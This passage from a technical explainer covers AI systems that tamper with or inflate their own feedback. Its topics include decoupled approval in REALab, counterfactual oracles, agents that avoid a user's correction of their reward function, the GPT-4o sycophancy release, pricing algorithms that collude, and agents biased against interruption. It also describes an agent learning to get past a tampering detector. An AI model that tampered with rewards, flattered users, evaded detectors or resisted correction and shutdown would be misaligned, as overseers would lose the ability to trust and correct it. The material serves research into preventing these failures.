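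Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured such changes at Google. They gave one fixed group of users a new version of the advertising system for months. In a parallel experiment, they gave the same version to a new random sample each day, drawn from people who almost always saw the old one. On any given day, both groups saw the same version, so any difference between them had to come from what the fixed group had experienced earlier. (Google identified users by browser cookies, so the groups were really groups of cookies.)

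*Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind the method, found that people's willingness to click on ads gradually approached a new level. The change depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, measured by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were. People who had seen better ads became more willing to click.

The daily samples work much like context swapping. Today's sample returns to the old version tomorrow, so any habits the new version creates affect the old version's results. A fixed group keeps using the same version, so the habits that version creates affect its own results. An A/B test with fixed groups can reward a version for its influence on users, if the test runs long enough for that influence to appear.

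Google acted on these measurements. In 2011, it changed its ad ranking to account for ads' long-term effect on users, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. This is direct evidence that selection by engineers can respond to changes in users, although the engineers were deliberately adjusting an advertising system, not selecting among learners that had discovered a form of influence. Users also benefited, because annoying them eventually cost Google money and so a longer horizon led to fewer ads. In the simulated recommender, a longer horizon led to more drift because the score measured only accuracy.

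A short test can favour a worse product. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, and they give up on the product only later. The paper also explains how survivorship bias can make a longer test misleading. If dissatisfied users leave and engineers average only over those who remain, the version that drove people away can look better. The simulated recommender's accuracy could rise in the same way if hard-to-predict users stopped visiting.

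Collis explains that platforms check the combined effect of many such choices by keeping a holdout group of users who receive none of the tested changes. Comparing everyone else with this group can reveal a shift that was too small to notice in any single test.

### Choosing which chatbot to release

Chatbot developers also use A/B tests to decide which models to release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision. Before a release, the company tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users who tried this update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.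 The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In this case, selection on users' reactions let a harmful behaviour through, but it probably didn't create it. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and OpenAI believes that this change, among others, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The ordinary training updates may therefore have produced the behaviour before any A/B test took place. The positive A/B test results also don't show that the model had changed its users, since many people may like flattery from the start.

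Selection through releases also happens much less often than selection in population-based training. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas each translation model in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments went through about 200 rounds of possible copying in one training run. However, OpenAI tests many smaller adjustments separately before combining them into an update, so more selection happens than the number of releases suggests.

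The metric affects what this selection can reward. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a New York Times investigation found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. A rating mostly reflects one answer or conversation, while a return rate also reflects habits the chatbot has helped form over several days, so choosing models by return rate would reward forming those habits. People also return because a chatbot is useful, and the reported emphasis on return rates doesn't show how much they counted when OpenAI chose between two models.

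A chatbot developer could use Google's method to find out more, giving one candidate model to a fixed group of users for several months and to a new sample of users each day. If the fixed group came to rate the model more highly, the users would have changed. The developer could then choose between models using only the daily samples, which would remove most of the credit a model gets for changing its users. But this would also remove the credit for good long-term effects, such as teaching people to ask better questions. Google would have had less reason to cut its ads if it had looked only at daily samples.

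## Can the push toward tampering be removed from the update?

When a company tests a product on a new sample of users each day, the ratings give the product little credit for changing people, because each day's raters used something else the day before. Engineers can build a similar separation into a single update. Uesato and colleagues have an agent take one action while it learns from the supervisor's opinion of another. They prove that, for one class of tampering, the expected update then contains no push toward tampering.

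### Feedback that an agent can corrupt

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that rewards reach the agent intact. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) expect this assumption to fail in many important applications, because the agent and the source of its feedback are parts of the same world. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise.

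Their alternative is the corrupt-feedback decision process, in which each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which names an action it wants feedback on.
2. The supervisor's true feedback on the query is δ(s, k).
3. The world moves to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version of the feedback, which can depend on s′, on k and on the true feedback.

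For the personal assistant, the state includes the user's state of mind. The corruption is the gap between the preferences the user reports and the idealised preferences they had before any manipulation.

No learning rule works under every kind of corruption. If the recorder always shows 5, for example, the feedback carries no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the new state but not on the query. A button that adds points to every score fits this description.

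In ordinary learning from approval, the agent asks about the action it takes, so k = a. The recorded score is δ(s, a) + c(s′). Because the action affects s′, the agent learns to maximise approval plus expected corruption. In the three-action example from the section on temporary tampering, tampering had a true value of −5 and a recorded reward of 5, so the corruption was 10. Doing the task scored 10, so it was still the best policy. If the button added 20 points instead, tampering would score 15, and the agent would still be tampering when training ended.

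### Acting on one draw and learning from another

Decoupled approval changes one line of the policy-gradient algorithm:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
3. It takes action a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. It receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), the supervisor's approval of k plus any corruption that a caused.
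5. It changes its parameters in proportion to that score times ∇log π(k|s), which makes k more likely if the score is high.

The expected update splits into two parts:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last term is a product of two averages because c(s′) depends on the action and on chance, which are both independent of k given the state and the policy. The second average is zero because probabilities always sum to one, which is also why ∇log p averaged to zero in the steering term. Only the gradient of true approval remains.

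In ordinary learning, the corruption part of the update is E[c(s′) ∇log π(a|s)]. This expectation doesn't split into a product of two expectations, because a affects s′. It is the push toward tampering, since it equals the gradient of the expected corruption, which has the same form as the steering term.

Here are the first expected steps in the three-action example, with the original 10-point button:

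| Action | Probability | True approval | Change in logit, ordinary | Change in logit, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.949 | 0 | −0.247 | +0.228 |
| Tamper | 0.050 | −5 | +0.237 | −0.238 |
| Do the task | 0.001 | 10 | +0.0097 | +0.0102 |

Tampering has the lowest true approval of the three actions, so the expected decoupled update always lowers its logit. The task reaches 50% after roughly 4,500 updates, compared with 14,000 under the ordinary rule, which first shifts toward tampering. Early progress is still slow because the task starts out rare and initial tampering pulls average approval below zero, which makes doing nothing better than average.

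Decoupling also makes lasting damage less likely. When each act of tampering had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming the recorder, ordinary training was almost certain to jam it. Under the decoupled rule, the agent tampers only about seven times before it settles on doing the task, so the chance of a jam is below 1%, though decoupling can't help once the recorder has jammed.

Individual updates still contain the corruption. If the agent presses the button while asking about doing nothing, the recorded approval of doing nothing is 10 points too high. These errors cancel only on average, so large corruptions make training noisier.

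Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling with a simpler but impractical method, in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. Tampering would then come too late to affect its own score. Decoupling achieves something similar without making the agent wait, but the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent doesn't take, without seeing what they would have led to.

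### What the proofs cover

With decoupling, policy-gradient training behaves on average as it would if nobody could tamper. Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for a policy that mixes two fixed experts in proportions set by one adjustable number. Each expected step shifts weight toward the expert with the higher true approval. In a neural network, a step that helps in one state can still do harm in another, as in ordinary training on honest feedback, even though corruption contributes nothing to the step on average.

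The paper doesn't prove that decoupled policy gradients reach an approval-optimal policy in general. Under standard conditions the gradient shrinks to zero, but it can do so at a poor policy. The paper proves convergence to the optimum only when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, which rules out most networks. If each action has its own logit in each state, the theorem by Mei, Xiao and colleagues on exact softmax gradients shows that the expected updates also converge to the optimum.

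The result for Q-learning is stronger. This method estimates the approval of each action in each state and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in the decoupled version, the difference between any two actions' estimates converges with probability one to the difference in their true approval. Corruption may shift the estimates, but it shifts them all equally, so the ranking is eventually correct and the convergence incentives are aligned. The proof applies to a finite table of states and actions. It also requires dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. Without this correction, the learner can settle on tampering.

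### The Unlock Door experiment

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper with their feedback. REALab has no protected channel for rewards, so the agent reads its feedback from the distance along one axis between two blocks, a base and an offset, which it can push or throw. At each step, the simulator writes the new value by moving the offset block. If the agent moves that block, it corrupts one reading, and the next write corrects it. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading, because the simulator still places the offset block relative to the base's original position.

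In the Unlock Door task, the agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. If it stands on a sensor, a door opens to a room with a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues first trained a learner that received the true reward directly. They then used its estimates of each action's long-run value as the simulated supervisor's approval for the other agents. This approval included no deliberate penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

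| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from giving the approval learners credit only for the immediate score, not from decoupling. The standard learner maximised recorded reward over the whole episode, so it gained by seeking out the blocks. The approval learners threw a block if they came across one while collecting apples, but had no incentive to look for one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval in the same way for language models, and note that the incentive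 to manipulate the approver remains.

Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% for the policy gradient. That matches the rate for the learner with secure reward, which probably knocked the blocks by accident, since it gained nothing by moving them. These figures are averages over only two training runs, but the approval learners' tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs. The small rise in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, is within the variation between runs.

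Penalising tampering was less reliable, because training against a learned tampering detector eventually produced an agent that could get past it. In a second task, Uesato and colleagues used a supervisor that had learned to avoid tampering, and policy-gradient learners tampered in about 1% of episodes with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore seems most useful when the supervisor can't recognise tampering.

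Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions. Corruption never depended on the query and was typically larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned at least 80% of the supervisor's return. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all of the processes, and the ordinary policy gradient succeeded in 35%.

### Actions that improve their own ratings

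The proof assumes that no action raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call actions that do this self-aggrandising, and they consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. The personal assistant probably violates it. If it gets a user hooked on games, the user will approve more of suggesting games, but probably not of answering emails promptly.

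Suppose an agent either does its task, with a true approval of 10, or tampers, with a true approval of −5. Tampering adds 30 points to the feedback, but only when the query is also about tampering. Under ordinary learning, the action and the query are the same, so tampering always scores 25, which is more than the task's 10. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability p, a query about tampering scores −5 + 30p on average, which exceeds 10 only when p is above one half. The updates therefore push an agent that starts out tampering 5% of the time toward the task, but push one that starts at 60% toward tampering.

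Decoupling thus replaces a constant push with one that depends on how common the behaviour already is. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' conjecture that their guarantees hold with high probability as long as self-aggrandising actions are rare enough at each step. They point out that decoupling worked in REALab, which doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption either.

Some other corruptions do no harm on average. For example, if tampering multiplied every score by the same positive factor, the expected update would change in length but not in direction.

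### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

For systems that answer questions, engineers can remove the influence itself during training. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle. After the system answers a question, one of two things happens:

- With a small probability, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated checker waits for the outcome and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.
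- Otherwise, the system gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

Let F be the quantity to be predicted, o the answer and S the scoring rule. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. An unread answer can't change F through its readers, so the steering term is zero even under a policy gradient. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes the unread case as a training episode, in which the system learns, and the read case as a use episode, in which it doesn't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the two cases as parallel worlds, with no causal path from the real world's outcome to the system's reward.

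The design changes both the update and the end point. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors react to forecasts. One of these companies earns 6 if nobody reads its forecast. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of that 6 plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when forecasts went unread, but it remained wrong about profits when forecasts were read. A forecaster that fitted the profits from read forecasts would settle on 10.5 for this company, which would then earn 10.5.

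Users of the oracle therefore get a forecast for a world slightly different from their own and have to allow for their own reactions to it, but the forecast no longer depends on where training began. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's AI could choose among several forecasts that would each come true if published, whereas the risk of a run without a published forecast is a single number. Publishing that number could still start a run, but training would not reward the AI for causing one.

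The oracle learns only from unread answers. If 1% of answers go unread, engineers need 100 questions to get one training example. The checker must also be able to find the true answer by itself and resist manipulation, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it can do both. To check a prediction about whether a medical treatment works, for instance, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the prediction. If an answer goes unread, people must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could then base its answer on how they will react to the second's answer.

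### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent may be able to alter its reward function, which is usually a program on a computer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses an idea it traces to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, Θₖ. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at a future time t and Θₜ is whatever reward function is in place by then. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so rewriting the function later doesn't improve its score.

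Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function changes to the correct one if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent that plans optimally changes the function to reward both objects and collects them all. An agent that uses its current reward function has no reason to make that change, but it may avoid the user, because a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will control all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user, and it collects diamonds after the correction.

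These results describe optimal plans, the end point of learning. They apply to the updates only if the learning rule also uses the current reward function to assign credit. An agent that learns from recorded rewards would still update on the inflated values after tampering.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the idea to the updates. When the agent receives a reward that differs from its prediction, the method works as follows:

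1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It estimates how much reward each copy would earn, using the original agent's current estimates of rewards and long-run values.
3. It keeps the experience for training only if including it doesn't lower the estimated return.

One test uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to 10. A copy trained on the inflated reward pursues rocks. The current estimate for a rock is still −1, so that copy scores lower and the agent discards the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, agents using the method performed about as well at the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

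Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimated return is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The estimates are good enough only if the agent begins with data free of tampering, since otherwise it can't distinguish tampering from progress. The extra training takes time. Such a filter could also reject a legitimate correction, because a policy that follows the correction may look worse by the agent's current standards.

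### Leaving one route out of the score

Path-specific objectives are the most general of these approaches. Farquhar and colleagues use them to make agents ignore rewards gained by influencing people's preferences. The designers choose a "delicate" part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. They then score each action as if that part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour.

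In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path. The short route then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to the change without getting credit for causing it.

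Farquhar and colleagues show that the earlier methods follow the same pattern but use different defaults. Optimising the current reward function holds that function at its present value. Decoupled approval uses the corruption that a separate action drawn from the agent's policy would cause.

This changes the objective, so it affects both levels. Updates that follow the new objective give no credit for changing the delicate part, and the best policy has no incentive to control it. But calculating the objective requires knowing what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally establish this for effects that unfold over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. For a recommender, they would need a model of how users' tastes would have developed without its influence.

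Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders, calculating it as if users' interests had either stayed at their starting values or developed under a default policy. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, whereas context swapping eventually led to more drift.

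The drift continued because the simulation's rules produce some drift under any recommender, even one that chooses articles at random. An accurate recommender changes users' interests faster because it shows each user the same topics more often.

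## Can tampering win when the feedback at each step favours honest behaviour?

In decoupled approval, an agent takes one action while asking the supervisor about another, so tampering raises the score equally whichever action the agent asks about. The honest action therefore has the higher expected score at any given moment. But a learner's estimates combine scores from many moments, and its policy changes between them. If the agent asks about tampering mostly in periods when it is also tampering, it will overestimate the value of tampering. This is a case of confounding, because the policy influences both which action the agent asks about and whether the score is corrupted, so the two become correlated although neither affects the other.

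Uesato and colleagues found this problem in decoupled Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action. The agent usually settled on tampering when they left out importance sampling, the correction that divides each update by the probability of the query.

### Two actions and a corrupted score

In their example, the honest action has a true approval of 1 and the tampering action 0. Tampering adds 10 points to the feedback, whichever action the query is about.

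Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time and draws its queries in the same proportions. The average corruption is then 0.5 when it prefers honesty and 9.5 when it prefers tampering. The average recorded scores are:

| Period | Queries about honesty | Queries about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers honesty | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent prefers tampering | 10.5 | 9.5 |
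| Two equally long periods, pooled | 1.95 | 9.05 |
| The same, with the correction | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Honesty scores one point more than tampering in each period, but tampering scores far more when we pool the periods. This is because 95% of the queries about tampering come from the period when all scores are inflated, and 95% of the queries about honesty come from the other period. The correction gives the two periods equal weight for both actions, which restores honesty's one-point advantage.

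The same thing happens in the updates. Without the correction, an action's value changes only when the agent asks about that action, so the expected change is proportional to

π(k) × (δ(k) + c̄ − Q(k))

where π(k) is the probability of asking about action k, δ(k) is its true approval, c̄ is the average corruption and Q(k) is its current value. Suppose both values are about 9.5 and honesty has just moved ahead. The honest value then changes by 0.95 × (1.5 − 9.5) = −7.6 and the tampering value by 0.05 × (0.5 − 9.5) = −0.45, both multiplied by the learning rate. The honest value falls about 17 times as fast, so the agent goes back to tampering almost at once. With the correction, π(k) cancels and the changes are −8 and −9, so honesty extends its lead.

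The expected feedback favours honesty by one point in both calculations, but the expected change in values favours honesty only under the corrected rule.

While the agent prefers tampering, its rare queries about honesty slowly raise the honest value until it exceeds the tampering value again. In Uesato and colleagues' plots, the honest value climbs steadily and then drops suddenly each time it overtakes the tampering value.

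The uncorrected learner can also settle on honesty. If it starts with low values and prefers honesty, the values in the illustration stay near 1.5 and 0.5. Uesato and colleagues therefore ran each method 100 times with random starting values, and counted the runs in which honesty had the higher value more than 80% of the time:

| Method | Runs favouring honesty |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
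| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning without decoupling | 0% |

Decoupling helps even without the correction, because an agent that seldom tampers at the start rarely asks about tampering while the feedback is corrupted. The same ranking appeared in the apple-collecting task, where the rate of tampering was 12% with decoupling and the correction, 19% with decoupling alone, and 26% without decoupling.

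The decoupled policy gradient doesn't need a separate correction. Its update uses ∇log π(k), which equals ∇π(k)/π(k), so it already divides by the probability of the query. It favoured honesty in 95% of the runs of the two-action example. In the other runs, the starting values were so unfavourable that the agent explored too little to learn.

### A short-sighted learner that keeps cooperating

Even when nothing corrupts the feedback, confounding can also keep an agent from learning the behaviour its incentive favours. Krueger and colleagues found this with the agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The agent should learn to defect, because defecting earns ½ more now and the learning rule doesn't count the resulting loss of 1 at the next step.

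They tested a Q-learner that acts at random 10% of the time, which means it takes its preferred action 95% of the time. If it mostly cooperates, its previous action was usually cooperation too, so defecting earns 0.95 × ½ − 0.05 × ½ = 0.45 on average. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Agent's usual action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
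| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better than cooperating by 0.5 in both rows. But cooperating in a cooperative period is better than defecting in a period of defection, and most of the learner's experience of each action comes from periods when it prefers that action.

Suppose the agent mostly cooperates. Its occasional random defections bring high rewards, so the value of defecting rises until it exceeds the value of cooperating, and the agent starts to defect deliberately. The first of these defections usually earns ½, because the agent cooperated just before, but the following ones earn −½. In this experiment, each value is the average of all the rewards the agent has received for that action. Because the agent has defected only rarely, a few negative rewards quickly lower the average for defecting. The value of cooperating hardly changes in the meantime,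 because the agent hardly ever cooperates, so cooperation soon has the higher value again.

In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Over 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated in ten, with its values for cooperating and defecting both staying near −0.07. In the other 20, it always defected, with values of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the second row of the table. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they have not proved that it lasts forever.

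To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of earning −½ by defecting, and set its first state as though it had just cooperated. Without an unusual start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with no incentive to invest in its own future can keep doing so, but not that this is common. Context swapping moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, so its own habits no longer predict the state it finds. It prevented this investment in every run.

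### Pricing software and spontaneous coupling

Economists have found similar behaviour in simulations of pricing software. Here the desirable outcome is competition, and the undesirable one is sellers keeping prices high without agreeing to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms punish a rival that cuts its price and then gradually return to cooperating.

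But high prices can arise without punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learners that have no memory of past play and so can't retaliate. Each of two players has two dollars and chooses whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, a player earns:

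| | Rival invests | Rival keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Invest (cooperate) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Keep the money (defect) | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting always pays 0.2 more. Yet when g was large, algorithms that explored 10% of the time cooperated for most of the simulation, with short spells of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling:

1. While both algorithms cooperate, their occasional experiments with defection pay well, and the estimated value of defecting rises.
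2. One algorithm begins to defect. Cooperating now pays its rival badly, so the rival soon defects too.
3. Both now earn 2.0, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly.
4. Neither has tried cooperating much in the meantime, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both cooperated. Both go back to cooperating.

This is the same cycle as in Krueger and colleagues' test, except that a second learner takes the place of the agent's own past. The algorithms explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

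Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a continuous-time approximation in which both algorithms start with the same estimates. The cooperative outcome exists only if the rate of exploration is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 this exploration rate is about 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. With 10% exploration, the paper's formulas imply that the algorithms prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. Mutual defection is also stable, so whether the algorithms reach this outcome depends on their initial estimates. Simulations with unequal starting estimates are chaotic but have similar averages.

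This happens because the algorithms learn about different actions at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if an algorithm updates every action at the same speed, and all the algorithms keep exploring, it learns the dominant strategy, meaning the action that is best whatever the others do. One way to equalise the speeds is to update every action after each round, using what it would have earned against the rival's actual choice. Uesato and colleagues' correction also evens out the speeds, by making the rarer updates larger.

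In a small pricing example, two sellers can each charge 0.5 or 2. Each earns 0.625 if both charge the low price and 1 if both charge the high one. If they choose different prices, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Pricing algorithms can stay at the high price indefinitely if they update only their estimate for the price they charged, but they always end up at the low price if they update their estimates for both. Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to a market with 100 possible prices, which explains why Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices in simulations where algorithms updated only the estimate for the price charged, and competitive prices where they updated the estimates for all prices. A seller can update its estimates for prices it didn't charge only if it can work out how much it would have sold at them.

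Other evidence suggests that the effect doesn't require Krueger and colleagues' artificial memory. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two short-sighted Q-learners can sustain moderate cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they learn slowly enough to retain past experience.

### When cooperation really is the better choice

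Cooperating can be the better strategy for algorithms that remember the last round and value future rewards. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two such Q-learners that share one table of values. It proves that they can move from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

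With the payoffs above, a player that defects against Pavlov gains 0.2 in that round but loses 1.6 in the next, when both players defect. Cooperation then resumes. Defecting is unprofitable if the player values the next round at more than 0.2/1.6, or 12.5%, of the present one. In this case, a learner that cooperates has correctly learned what is best in the long run. A memoryless learner would still gain by defecting but fails to discover this.

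The proof requires starting values that are suitably optimistic. Without exploration, learning then proceeds in three phases:

1. Both players defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls below the optimistic value of cooperating there.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls.
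3. Cooperating after mutual cooperation becomes the preferred action, and they keep doing it.

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that the learners reach a cooperative strategy, Pavlov, with high probability if they explore a little and learn slowly. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate was 20%, because Pavlov was no longer stable. Neural-network versions of the learner also reached Pavlov, after about 6,000 training steps. The main limitation is that the learners share one table, whereas competing firms would each train their own. Earlier simulations with separate learners still produced cooperation most of the time, but the players kept switching between strategies.

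### Do the pricing algorithms punish each other?

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms also take into account the last round's prices and future profits, so either explanation could apply to them. To test which one does, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Two sellers choose among 15 prices, and each sees both prices from the previous round. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Across 1,024 trained pairs, the average price was about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

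They then stopped the learning and forced one seller to undercut the other for one round. As Calvano and colleagues had found, the rival cut its price too, and in 98% of pairs both sellers returned to their earlier pricing. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, so the rival's response looked like an effective deterrent.

Further tests made this less convincing. Rivals also cut their prices when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price. This doesn't rule punishment out, because a punishment strategy can respond to any departure from the usual price. A better test is whether a seller could profit from some other departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best possible response to each trained rival would raise a seller's long-run profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were responding optimally in only one pair. The high prices lasted because the sellers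 never tried the departures that would have raised their profits.

This is consistent with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their pairs had reached an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand the earlier check to have considered a single departure followed by a return to the usual strategy, while their own check allowed a seller to keep departing. When they trained five pairs by a procedure closer to the original, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4%.

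The learned behaviour was specific to each pair. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, without letting them learn further, the average price fell to about 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had earlier seen a similar fall when they rematched sellers that were still learning, but prices partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

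These results suggest that much of the collusion in this market comes from what the learners fail to explore. They don't show that spontaneous coupling is the cause, because Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis covers only learners without memory. The rivals' responses also deterred the simplest kind of undercutting.

### Speed and realism

Critics object that this kind of learning is too slow to matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for two million rounds, which would take about 228 years at one price change an hour. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but judging by the rematching test, what it learned there might not carry over to a real competitor.

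Calvano and colleagues attribute the slowness to Q-learning itself and speculate that better algorithms would be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) supports this view. In some runs, more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same kind of market, and reached strategies that were best responses to each other. Faster algorithms may therefore make genuine collusion more likely, even if they are less prone to the errors that sustain spontaneous coupling.

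The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Most studies have only two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that both theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more. Giving sellers more prices to choose from also weakens collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 with the same amount of training, the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. Coupling also depends on the algorithms changing course almost together. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that memoryless algorithms have trouble synchronising on high prices when they update at different times, and suggests that regulators could reduce collusion by adding random delays.

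Some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that the margins rose gradually, as they would if the software had to learn. Both findings fit collusion by learning algorithms, but we can't tell from prices and margins alone whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or had stopped trying them.

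## Why do some reinforcement learners resist interruption while others ignore it?

The values a Q-learner learns depend on how its update combines experiences, as the pricing algorithms showed. The same is true when people sometimes override an agent's actions, for instance by stopping a robot. Some learning rules produce agents that avoid or disable the override, while others produce agents that act as if nobody will ever interrupt them. For rules that learn the value of each action, the difference comes from which action the update assumes will come next.

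*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of bringing in boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages only 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its training data would probably introduce another bias.

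### Replacing the agent's policy for a while

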